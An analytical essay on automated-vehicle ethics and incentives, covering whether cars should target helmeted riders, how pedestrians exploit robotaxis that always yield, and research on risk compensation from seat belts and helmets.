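| Always the helmeted rider | 5.7% | 0% | 57 |
| The helmeted rider 61% of the time | 3.5% | 3.5% | 70 |
| Either rider, by coin flip | 2.8% | 4.5% | 73 |
| Always the bareheaded rider | 0% | 9.0% | 90 |

*Illustrative figures from the helmet model.*

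The principle that careful people should not bear more risk because they were careful can mean two things. It could require that the helmeted rider be no likelier to die than the bareheaded one, which would allow the car to hit the helmeted rider up to 61 percent of the time. Or it could require that the helmet keep all the protective value it has in an ordinary crash, which only the coin flip achieves. The principle does not support always hitting the bareheaded rider, because that would give the helmeted rider more protection than the helmet itself provides.

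The opposing claim is that equal concern for both riders means saving whoever is most likely to die. The rider without a helmet has more to lose from the collision, so sparing them need not be favouritism. A doctor in an emergency ward treats the patient in the greatest danger first, without asking who was more careful. On this view, the helmet only indicates who would be hurt worse. Flipping a coin raises deaths from 57 to 73 per 1,000 encounters, and the people who would die because of it could fairly ask how it helped anyone.

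The analogy with the doctor is imperfect, because the doctor makes the less urgent patient wait but does not injure them. The car also repeats its choice, so the burden always falls on riders who wear helmets. The argument from equal concern seems to me the better one for a single encounter, but the complaint about a standing policy is harder to dismiss.

 The burden is small, though. On the model's figures, cars would hit about ten more helmeted riders a year, out of some 6.5 million.

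The European expert group gives some weight to both claims. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* recommends that no category of road user, such as cyclists or motorcyclists, should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. It also suggests that cars could take extra care around vulnerable people, such as by giving cyclists more room, as long as the total harm to other groups does not rise above its current level. If regulators treated helmeted and bareheaded riders as separate categories, this limit alone would not rule out targeting helmeted riders. Self-driving cars might prevent so many ordinary crashes that these riders would be safer than today even if the cars aimed for them when forced to choose whom to hit.

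### Whether careless riders deserve it

Lin expected some readers to appeal to what the riders deserve, arguing that the bareheaded rider could easily have worn a helmet, so the careful rider should not be harmed in the other's place.

Some proposals for automated driving do take responsibility into account. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) describes an approach that the engineer Chris Gerdes developed with colleagues at Ford. If someone runs a red light in front of the car, the car must do everything it physically can to avoid hitting them, but it may not endanger anyone else to do so. It would not swerve away from a cyclist at fault into a law-abiding driver, even if the driver would probably be hurt less. The principle depends on who caused the emergency, and riding without a helmet doesn't cause one. If a helmeted rider cut in front of the car, the car could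 not swerve into a bareheaded rider to avoid the collision.

The collision would be a far too severe punishment for riding without a helmet. Many American states let most adults do so, so there may be no offence to punish, and a 9 percent chance of death is a harsh penalty even where it is illegal. The punishment would also be arbitrary. With 30 percent of riders not wearing helmets, cars that always hit such a rider in forced choices would strike about 20 of these 2.8 million people a year, or one in 140,000, and the rest would go unpunished.

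The car also can't know why a rider has no helmet. A thief may have taken it, or the rider may have lent it to a passenger. Better cameras would only show more reliably that the helmet is missing. Finding out the reason is part of a court's job. A court hears the accused, requires proof and allows appeals, none of which is possible in the second before a crash. The Ethics Commission similarly argues that courts judge human drivers afterwards in light of special circumstances, and that programmers can't readily turn such judgments into general rules beforehand.

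A more modest claim is that riders without helmets knowingly accepted a greater danger, and so have less reason to complain if a coin flip selects them to be hit. This avoids the objections to punishment, but it supports ignoring helmets rather than targeting riders without them, because someone who accepts the risk of crashing without a helmet has not agreed to be the preferred target.

### What people choose when they can decline to choose

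In July 2014 the robotics site Robohub and the Open Roboethics initiative asked readers about Lin's cases. Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) reports these answers:

| What the car should do | Helmet or no helmet | SUV or compact car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake and do nothing else | 45% | 37% |
| Lack the ability to detect the difference | 30% | 25% |
| Hit the better-protected party | 2% | 20% |
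| Hit the less-protected party | 10% | 3% |

Another 3 percent wanted the car to choose between the motorcyclists at random. Hardly anyone wanted it to minimize harm by hitting the helmeted rider, yet 52 percent favoured minimizing overall harm when asked about crashes in general. Ten times as many respondents would hit the SUV as would hit the helmeted rider. Robohub suggests that this is because the helmeted rider has the moral high ground, while there is nothing wrong with driving a compact car. Respondents may also have thought that people in an SUV would be fairly safe, unlike a motorcyclist in a helmet. They were not keen on punishment either, with 70 percent saying that a car should not always choose to hit people who break traffic laws and 20 percent saying that it could.

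The poll is weak evidence of public opinion. The invitation, Robohub's *Reader poll* (2014), was open to anyone who came across it and introduced the subject through Lin's article, so respondents were people interested in robots who had just heard about the problem from a critic of targeting. The write-up gives percentages but not the number of respondents. It also counts braking as a vote for chance, though some readers may have chosen it because they thought it was safest.

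A more formal study by Bigman and Gray found a similar reluctance to choose. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reports that 79.7 percent of participants preferred to save people of high status when they had to choose whom to save, but only 12.7 percent did once they could ask for equal treatment. With that option, 61.1 percent wanted the car to ignore age. Hölzer also argues that a recent book reversed the study's figures on numbers of lives, and that 81.6 percent chose equal treatment over saving the larger group. However, 53.1 percent still wanted to spare people who followed the rules. That is in tension with the Robohub result, although preferring to spare the law-abiding is milder than a rule of always hitting offenders.

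### What official guidance allows

The Ethics Commission strictly prohibits any distinction between potential victims based on personal features. It lists age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, but not helmets. On a narrow reading, the ban covers only traits that belong to the person, so a car could take helmets into account. The commission also accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, including programming that prefers an injury to a death. A designer could cite this in favour of hitting the helmeted rider. But such programming must lower everyone's risk equally, and targeting riders with helmets raises their risk. The commission could not agree on what to do when an emergency already threatens several lives, which arguably includes the helmet case, and called for further study.

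Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving has similar requirements. As Hölzer summarizes it, a vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm, gives human life the highest priority, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Reducing harm favours hitting the helmeted rider, but the ban on weighing lives may forbid it, again depending on whether a helmet is a personal characteristic.

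The question does not arise under R157, an older UN regulation on automated lane keeping. A car may swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking, does not cause a collision with another road user in its path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably. A car that meets these conditions cannot swerve away from one motorcyclist into another, regardless of which one is wearing a helmet.

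The European expert group likewise warns that it may be unethical and illegal to let a car actively decide to hit a specific person. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* treats such dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. Under this approach, the car's behaviour is acceptable by default if the car followed the group's principles throughout the lead-up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

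Newer documents put more emphasis on the severity of harm. Chinese guidelines from July 2025 call on automated systems to respect life and actively seek to minimize harm in unavoidable accidents (Li, 2025, *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*). Their basic principles also include fairness and the avoidance of bias (Liu, *事关驾驶自动化技术!科技部重磅发布*). In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, endorsed by China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, among others (Connected Automated Driving, 2026, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*). The January draft of the regulation required a system that cannot avoid a collision to "aim to mitigate its severity" (quoted in Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*).

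Neither the Chinese wording nor the UN draft settles how to choose between two people. Taken literally, both favour hitting the helmeted rider, though their drafters may have been thinking only of hard braking. Some standards deliberately leave the choice open. For example, ASN's *Sécurité routière*, a guidance document on the ethics of fully autonomous vehicles, sets no requirements for the outcomes of ethical decisions.

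### Braking by default

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book, which Hölzer reviews, recommends that cars protect the larger group and disregard personal characteristics. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, replies that cars should brake by default. A swerving car may roll over, leave the road or encounter people it has not detected, and other drivers may react unpredictably. Until a car can estimate these risks reliably, it can't determine whether swerving is the less harmful act.

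Two Chinese papers disagree about whether autonomous cars need moral rules. Li Dashan, in *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms*, argues that a car should be an expert driver, which requires traffic rules but not a moral theory such as utilitarianism. Luo and Mei, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, reply that moral algorithms are necessary to reduce accident losses and clarify responsibility, and that the government should impose one standard on the whole industry. A single public standard would make a commitment easier to believe. If that standard were to minimize harm, it would also strengthen the incentive, since every rider would face the same rule from every car.

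Manufacturers could face liability for either choice. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that a company whose car deliberately took one life to save five would probably face significant liability. Lin, quoted by Robohub, warns that there could also be liability if a car had information that could have saved a life and did not use it. He concludes that cars may need to avoid collecting such information.

A car that only brakes hits whichever rider is in its path, so wearing a helmet doesn't change a rider's chance of being hit. Braking therefore affects incentives the same way a coin flip does, and it too passes over the least harmful act whenever swerving into the helmeted rider would have saved a life. But Hölzer defends braking on the grounds that the car is uncertain what a swerve would do. Better sensors and predictions would weaken that defence, though they wouldn't remove the helmeted rider's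 complaint or the effect on other riders' habits.

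## Pedestrians, drivers and vehicles that yield

Once someone is in the road, stopping is nearly always the least harmful choice. A car that brakes for whoever is in its path therefore gives pedestrians a reason to step in front of it, though it gives motorcyclists no reason to ride without helmets. The pedestrian case is much closer to everyday life than the helmet case because cars that behave roughly this way already carry passengers, and researchers have run experiments on how people respond.

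### The crosswalk game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares a car and a pedestrian meeting at a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The driver and the pedestrian each want to go first, but both would rather wait than collide. Because the pedestrian has far more to lose, and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone, pedestrians on most streets today give way even when they have the right of way.

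Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, illustrate the game with invented payoffs.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian walks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car yields | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Car drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −1,000 |

*The car's payoff comes first, then the pedestrian's.*

A pedestrian who waits gets −1 whatever the car does. One who walks gets 1 if the car yields and −1,000 if it doesn't. If the car yields with probability p, walking is better when

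p − 1,000(1 − p) > −1,

which requires p to be above 99.8 percent. The pedestrian should therefore wait if drivers fail to stop more than about one time in 500. If the car is certain to stop, walking is the best response, however terrible a crash would be.

The car has to be very reliable, though not perfect. If being hit were a thousand times worse than in the table, walking would be worthwhile only if the car failed to stop in fewer than one in 500,000 encounters.

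Millard-Ball adds that the car must have enough room to brake. With a reaction time of half a second and hard braking (7 metres per second squared), a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 9 metres from 30 km/h. Software cannot guarantee that the car will stop in time for someone who steps out closer than that.

Pedestrians' incentives also depend on whether they can tell which cars are automated. Suppose human drivers fail to yield one time in 50 and automated cars never fail. If pedestrians can't tell them apart, the payoffs in the table make stepping out worthwhile only when about 90 percent of cars are automated. If automated cars are easy to recognize, people can take advantage of even the first one on the road. Şahin and colleagues report that some companies have tested unmarked cars to avoid harassment.

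### Jaywalking in virtual reality

Şahin and colleagues tested the prediction by having 36 people deliver pizzas across a virtual street. Traffic came in two waves, about three seconds apart. Participants could cross between the waves or wait until all the cars had passed. The first car in the second wave was either automated or driven by a human. The researchers told participants that automated cars would always yield and that human drivers might not.

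The average probability that a participant crossed was 73 percent in front of an automated car and 26 percent in front of a human-driven one. Participants could ask a human driver to stop by making a gesture and pressing a button, which worked half the time. When the researchers compared automated cars only with human drivers who would stop if asked, the probabilities were nearly equal (71 and 72 percent). Participants therefore seem to have responded to the risk rather than to automation itself. However, the second comparison is weaker because it excludes 336 of the 860 trials and selects the rest partly by what participants chose to do.

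A virtual police officer cut the chance of crossing from 38 percent, when participants were alone, to 16 percent. The officer caught people half the time, and those who were caught earned nothing for that delivery. In urgent trials, crossing early earned two points and waiting earned one, so a 50 percent chance of earning nothing cancelled the advantage of crossing early. In the other trials, waiting earned as many points as crossing early, so the officer made crossing early the worse choice. Participants therefore responded to the police roughly as they would if they were maximizing their expected points.

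Participants weren't simply maximizing points, since they crossed early in about 35 percent of non-urgent trials, where doing so earned nothing extra. They may have been impatient or enjoying the game. A mother and child waiting at the kerb made no difference on average, but another pedestrian walking into the road raised the chance of crossing to about 74 percent. That pedestrian also stopped the traffic, so participants may have been using the gap rather than copying the pedestrian.

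The participants were mostly young, with an average age of 25, and they rated the realism of the virtual street as low. A collision would also have harmed them much less than a real one. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to real streets, although its direction fits the theory.

If cars always stop, a fine only has to outweigh the time a jaywalker saves. Someone who saves 20 seconds and values their time at $20 an hour gains about 11 cents. If the police caught one jaywalker in 100, a fine of a little over $11 would deter that person, but if they caught one in 10,000, it would take about $1,100.

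The law has become more lenient toward jaywalking. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* lists places that have decriminalized it, including Virginia in 2020, California in 2023 and New York City in 2024. Robotaxis could record offenders with their own cameras, but the essay argues that no Western city would accept the political backlash from fining people this way. It favours social pressure instead, perhaps helped by a loud alarm that draws attention to anyone obstructing a robotaxi.

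### Why some people are more cautious

Other studies have found no difference, or more caution around automated cars. Şahin and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in which 180 people waited longer before crossing when some or all of the cars were automated. In another experiment they cite, people hesitated more in front of automated cars under some conditions, but relied mainly on how the cars moved.

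Observations outside the laboratory are also mixed. Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, report that Jayaraman and colleagues found pedestrians expected fully automated vehicles to always stop for them, but in the real world behaved no discernibly differently around these vehicles than around human-driven ones. In a study by Rothenbucher and colleagues, which they also review, pedestrians met a car that appeared to have no driver. Most stepped out without hesitation, though they were more careful when the car drove aggressively.

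These findings may be consistent if people are wary of an unfamiliar machine but become bolder once they expect it to stop. Şahin and colleagues told their participants what to expect, to imitate people who had lived with such cars for years. They suggest this could explain why their results differ from the 180-person study. They also cite an experiment in which automated cars kept driving past without yielding. After a few had passed, participants stepped out anyway, relying on what they had heard about emergency brakes.

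Trust in automated vehicles seems to affect when pedestrians cross. In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks travelling in a convoy and asked when they would cross. Participants who trusted the trucks more saw less risk, and perceived risk had the strongest influence on the gap they accepted. The average accepted gap was 5.35 seconds. But the participants were choosing gaps between moving trucks, so the study doesn't show how readily people would force a truck to stop.

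Motamedi and colleagues surveyed 212 people about whether they intended to cross in front of fully automated vehicles. People who felt in control of the crossing, liked the technology, or took cues from other pedestrians had stronger intentions to cross. Respondents rated their experience with such vehicles at only 1.67 out of 5 on average, so their answers reflect expectations more than habits. If habits take years to form, early observations will understate how much people eventually exploit cars that yield.

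### The freezing robot problem

The freezing robot problem arises when a robot is so cautious in a shared space that it makes little or no progress. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, explain that people quickly learn to push in front of a robot that stops for every obstacle. On a busy street, such a robot might hardly move. To solve this, they propose a game called Sequential Chicken, in which the vehicle usually gives way but always keeps some chance of going first.

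In this game, the car and the pedestrian approach the same point. Each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to go fast or slow. If only one slows down, the other goes first. If both make the same choice, they remain on course to collide and must choose again from closer range. The model measures losses in seconds, and it counts a crash as the number of seconds a person would give up to avoid it.

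A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that giving way costs one second and that each matching choice brings the two players one turn closer to a crash. Let c be the expected cost, in seconds, of reaching the next turn with the conflict unresolved. In equilibrium, each player slows down with probability

(c − 1)/(2c − 1),

which makes the other player indifferent between going fast and slow. The expected cost one turn earlier is then c²/(2c − 1). Starting with the cost of a crash and working backwards gives these probabilities.

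| Turns left | Crash costs 3 seconds | Crash costs 100 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0% | 22% |
| 6 | 0% | 42% |
| 4 | 4% | 48% |
| 2 | 31% | 49% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% |

*Chance that each player slows down on a given turn in the simplified game.*

Players who think a crash would be very bad start yielding early, while those who think it would be only slightly bad wait until the last moment. Researchers can therefore estimate how bad players think a crash would be from how close they get before yielding. The probability of yielding never rises above one half because two players who both slow down are still on course to collide.

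The threat works only if the car sometimes carries it out. In the simplified game, players who start nine turns apart collide about 20 percent of the time if a crash counts as a loss of 3 seconds, and 0.5 percent if it counts as a loss of 100. If it counts as a loss of a million seconds, they collide about once in two million encounters, provided they start far enough apart. At that rate, the 400,000 weekly robotaxi trips that Walker Smith and Wansley report would still produce about one collision a week if each trip included five contested crossings.

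Soni and Fox describe a less dangerous threat, in which the car comes uncomfortably close to people instead of risking a crash. It could cause discomfort often rather than serious harm very rarely. Pedestrians would still have a reason to give way if they disliked the close approach more than the delay.

### A slow car and 27 pedestrians

Soni and Fox tested Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle large enough to carry one person. For safety, they limited its speed to 0.2 metres per second, much slower than walking. They also slowed the pedestrians by requiring them to put one foot on every floor tile. A passenger held down a switch while the vehicle was moving and could stop it immediately by letting go. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings, which gave 572 recorded moments when the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to arrive together.

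The pedestrian eventually went first in 57 percent of these contested states. This figure is a poor guide to who would go first on an ordinary street, because the experimenter kept changing the car's starting position to create close contests. After the pedestrian won, the car started closer to the crossing point on the next attempt, and after the pedestrian lost, it started further away. The car was also programmed to treat a crash as equivalent to losing 100 seconds, which favors giving way earlier than a smaller penalty would.

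The model best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour when it treated a crash as only as bad as a 3-second delay. Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds in real traffic. But a car moving at 0.2 metres per second was unlikely to hurt anyone, and participants knew that the passenger could stop it. The model also counts coming very close as a crash, so the 3 seconds may partly measure discomfort. The result supports the prediction that pedestrians yield more as the car gets closer, but it doesn't measure how much people fear being hit.

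The passenger, who served as safety operator, made three emergency stops. Each time, the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. These pedestrians took more risk because they expected someone to stop the car, which is a small example of the behaviour that worries critics of cars that always yield.

The experiment had no comparison group facing a car that always gave way. It therefore can't show whether Sequential Chicken makes pedestrians less likely to push in front, or how much time it saves passengers.

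### Drivers who take less care

Human drivers can also take advantage of cautious automated cars, for example by cutting in front of them. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models this as a leader-follower game. A manufacturer first decides how much to spend on sensors, which determines how careful its cars are. Drivers then decide how much care to take around those cars. Courts divide the cost of a crash according to each side's negligence.

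In the main example, the chance that an encounter between an automated car and a human driver ends in a crash is

1/(10a + 10h + 1),

where a is the automated car's care and h is the driver's. If a is 1 and h is 0.5, the chance is 6.3 percent. If the car's care rises to 1.3 and the driver's falls to 0.3, the chance is 5.9 percent. Crashes become less likely as long as the car gains more care than the driver gives up.

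As automated cars grow to 70 percent of traffic, the manufacturer makes them more careful and human drivers become less careful around them. Beyond that point, both trends reverse slightly. So few human drivers remain that the manufacturer saves more by buying cheaper sensors than it loses through extra crashes. Human drivers take the same care around each other throughout.

The total crash rate falls as automated cars spread, even though human drivers take less care, so in Misselhorn and Loh's terms the incentive is adverse but not perverse. Di and colleagues call this loss of care moral hazard, but it is at least partly risk compensation, since a driver who meets a more careful car is also less likely to crash.

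These results come from a simulation, not from observations of drivers. Di and colleagues chose the parameters partly to ensure that the game had a single equilibrium. They also compared the model with rough estimates of real crash rates. For human drivers, they divided 69 crashes by 8,295 traffic incidents and reported 0.08, although the answer is 0.008. For automated cars, they divided crashes by the number of times a human had to take over, which is a different kind of event from a traffic incident. The model shows that roads can become safer even when drivers become less careful, but it does not show how much less careful real drivers will become.

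Crash records offer a limited check on whether drivers take less care around robotaxis. *Rise of the machines*, a study by IIHS, found that the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. If drivers behind robotaxis had become much more careless, Waymo's cars might have been rear-ended more often than human drivers were. But smoother braking by the robotaxis could hide some loss of care.

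### Robotaxis become more assertive

Waymo has already made its cars less deferential. For example, they will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, who said it had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding the service in San Francisco and said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

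Ludwick's reasons concern busy streets in general, so the change isn't evidence that pedestrians had been exploiting the cars. It does show that an operator may have its cars yield less when constant yielding causes too much delay, which would give pedestrians more reason to wait.

The new driving style has drawbacks. One San Francisco pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo for making an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because California law did not yet let them cite a driverless car. Some passengers liked the change, including one who had avoided taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough.

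*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, as well as disruption to emergency services. Close calls can come from assertive driving or from people stepping out too late, so counting them would not by itself show whose behaviour had changed.

### What the injury figures can show

Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than it would expect from human drivers, or 841 fewer, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These figures cover about 271 million driverless miles and count crashes regardless of fault.

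Quartz (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports a 93 percent reduction in pedestrian injury crashes over 220 million miles through March 2026. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the advantage in the newer data is again greater for pedestrians and cyclists than for crashes overall.

An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found a 92 percent reduction in pedestrian injury crashes. If the two analyses are comparable, the reduction over the roughly 163 million miles added since the earlier one was about 93 percent. Through March 2026, neither pedestrians' growing familiarity with the cars nor the more assertive driving seems to have caused a large rise in injuries. The average could hide a modest rise late in the period.

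Independent evidence is consistent with this but older. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting the kinds of crashes people usually report to the police. The data end in December 2024, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes, so they can't show the effect of the later change in driving style. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly worse than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

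Raw crash counts can give a different impression from rates per mile. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

None of these figures measures how often people step in front of robotaxis. A pedestrian who forces a car to stop and walks on unhurt does not appear in the crash data, so the reduction could be 93 percent however often this happens. Changing Lanes claims that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are beginning to learn that robotaxis won't insist on their right of way, but it offers no measurements. To measure a change in behaviour, researchers would need to count how often people step out at the same crossings over several years, in front of both robotaxis and human-driven cars.

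### When delay leads to injury

The immediate effect of exploitation is delay. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball comparing the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". If each of those 400,000 weekly trips took a minute longer, passengers would lose about 6,700 hours a week.

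But pedestrians would gain time. In the payoff table, the total is the same whether the car yields and the pedestrian walks or the pedestrian waits and the car drives on. Exploiting the car then only transfers time from passengers to pedestrians, which a city might welcome. The total is worse if a line of traffic, a bus or an ambulance has to stop behind the robotaxi.

Injuries become more likely if people carry the habit over to cars that might not stop. Suppose that people who step out mistake a human-driven car for an automated one 1 time in 100, and that human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 50. One step-out in 5,000 would then end in a collision, so a city with 100,000 step-outs a week would have about 20 collisions a week. A pedestrian with the payoffs in the table would still step out, because the risk is below one in 500. Someone who put a more realistic value on their life would wait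 if they knew the odds.

Delay can also lead to injuries if it makes passengers choose to drive themselves. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three futures that Millard-Ball considers. Pedestrians could take over city centres, with cars dropping their passengers at the edge. Governments could keep people out of the road with fences and fines. Or people could find self-driving cars too slow and keep driving themselves, in which case most of the safety benefit would disappear. If robotaxis have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, each mile that shifts back to a human driver has more than five times the risk of one.

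More assertive robotaxis could therefore reduce injuries overall even if they were somewhat more dangerous. If their injury-crash rate rose from 18 to 20 percent of the human rate, a 2.5 percent increase in robotaxi travel would offset the extra injuries, provided the new trips replaced trips in human-driven cars. If the new passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, the gain would be smaller, and there might be none. The added danger could also fall mainly on pedestrians, including people who had always waited at the kerb.

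## What studies of risk compensation have found

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car that always stops trades some of the safety the car provides for time. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers of safer cars do the same, and give up all of the extra safety. If that were generally true, AI systems that protected people better would save nobody. Researchers have since looked for the effect with seat belts, helmets, masks and medicines. They often disagree about whether people take more risk at all, but relatively few have found that people take enough extra risk to cancel the protection.

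### Peltzman and his critics

In the mid to late 1960s, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, American regulators required new cars to have a padded dashboard, a seat belt for everyone in the car, dual brakes, a windshield that was hard to break through and a steering column that absorbed some of the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without these devices. Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, objected that these studies ignored how drivers respond and how much safety buyers would have paid for without any rule.

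Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarizes Peltzman's theory, in which drivers choose a level of "driving intensity" by weighing more time to earn money against a higher chance of a crash. A padded dashboard makes a crash less harmful to the driver, so in the theory drivers choose to go faster. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists then face more dangerous drivers but have no added protection.

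Peltzman tested this by studying trends in published death figures alongside economic and other variables. He concluded that the offset was "virtually complete". The rules seemed to have saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. This pattern supports his theory better than the total does, because ineffective devices would not have endangered pedestrians. The summary of his longer study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), is milder and describes the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

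A trend analysis has to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. The expected benefit was about a sixth of those deaths, so an error of that size in the estimate could produce Peltzman's result or erase it. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) contains a "model" of pedestrian deaths that Joksch constructed to illustrate how researchers can misuse trend models, as well as Peltzman's reply. Robertson argued that the standards had reduced deaths, citing data Peltzman had not considered. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) returned to the time series and found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger than the offset.

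### Partial, full and more than full offset

Crandall and Graham thought the key question for policy was how much offsetting occurs. Suppose that a device would cut harm by a fraction e if nobody changed their behaviour, and that people respond by exposing themselves to k times as much danger. Harm is then k(1 − e) times its old level, and the share of the expected gain that people give up is

(k − 1)(1 − e)/e.

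The offset is partial if this share is between 0 and 1, and full if it is exactly 1. If the share is above 1, the offset is more than full, and the incentive is perverse in Misselhorn and Loh's sense.

The table shows how much more danger people would have to accept to fully offset a safety measure's protection. The seat-belt figure comes from crash tests cited in Maheshri and Winston's *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026), and the bicycle-helmet figure from a meta-analysis of 40 studies described in *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*.

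| Protection | Harm prevented if behaviour stays the same | Extra danger that cancels the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American car rules of the 1960s | 17% | 20% |
| Motorcycle helmets (deaths) | 37% | 59% |
| Seat belts (deaths) | 45% | 82% |
| Bicycle helmets (serious head injuries) | 69% | 223% |
| An imaginary drug | 90% | 900% |

*The more effective the protection, the more reckless people have to become to cancel it.*

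A full offset is plausible for the car rules, because it would require drivers to take 20 percent more risk, and they might well do that. It is much less plausible for bicycle helmets, because wearers would need to have more than three times as many crashes.

The calculation changes when the extra risk also endangers people without the protection. Suppose 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year, and new devices would cut occupant deaths to 64. If drivers then take 10 percent more risk, about 70 occupants and 22 pedestrians die. The occupants keep 60 percent of their gain, but the pedestrians are worse off. If drivers take 19 percent more risk, total deaths return to about 100, made up of 76 occupants and 24 pedestrians. Total deaths can therefore stay the same while danger shifts from people inside cars to people outside them, as Peltzman believed had happened.

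### Seat belts and seat-belt laws

Maheshri and Winston argue that most research on car safety overstates the benefits because it ignores how people respond. Studies based on crash tests or police accident reports find that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies that compare death rates across whole states as seat-belt laws come into force find a reduction of about 10 percent. Crash tests have no driver who might speed up, and police reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash, but state death rates reflect both faster driving and avoided crashes.

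If a seat belt cuts deaths in a crash by 45 percent, but by only 10 percent once drivers have responded to it, their response would offset 78 percent of the gain. That is a very large offset, but still a partial one.

But the two figures may not measure the same thing. The first is the benefit to a person who wears a belt, while a state-level study measures the effect of a law that changes only some drivers' habits. If a law raised belt use from 40 to 60 percent, and a belt cut its wearer's risk of death by 45 percent, occupant deaths would fall by about 11 percent even if nobody drove differently. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies estimate different quantities but say that differences in context cannot explain the gap. This arithmetic suggests that the difference in what the studies measure could explain much of it.

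Maheshri and Winston also point out that American belt use rose from roughly 70 percent in 2000 to 92 percent in 2023, while highway deaths fell by only about 2 percent. If belts prevent 45 percent of deaths among people who wear them, that rise should have cut occupant deaths by about 14 percent. Risk compensation could explain the difference, but so could more driving, drivers distracted by phones, or more deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists, whom belts don't protect. Maheshri and Winston concede that the comparison does not hold other influences constant, though they find it hard to identify any large enough to explain the difference.

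Maheshri and Winston reject comparisons between two people in the same crash because such comparisons take the crash as given. Their criticism also applies to Deutermann's 37 percent figure for motorcycle helmets. If helmets led motorcyclists to ride faster, the comparison would miss the additional crashes caused by the higher speed.

Researchers disagree about whether airbags lead people to drive more dangerously. Winston, Maheshri and a colleague found in 2006 that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. But *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) cites another study that attributed the apparent harm from airbags to the kind of drivers who chose them.

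### Bicycle helmets and passing distance

The psychologist Ian Walker rode a bicycle fitted with hidden sensors around Salisbury and Bristol, sometimes with a helmet and sometimes without. He kept to set distances from the kerb and recorded 2,355 vehicles overtaking him. In a 2007 paper, he reported that drivers left an average of 8.5 centimetres less room when he wore the helmet. He suggested that drivers saw less risk in passing a cyclist with a helmet, so that one person's protection made other people less careful.

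Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, re-analysed the same data. After they adjusted for vehicle size, city and distance from the kerb, the difference shrank to 5.8 centimetres but remained statistically significant. Other factors had larger effects. For example, drivers left 28 centimetres more room when Walker rode a quarter of a metre from the kerb than when he rode a metre further out.

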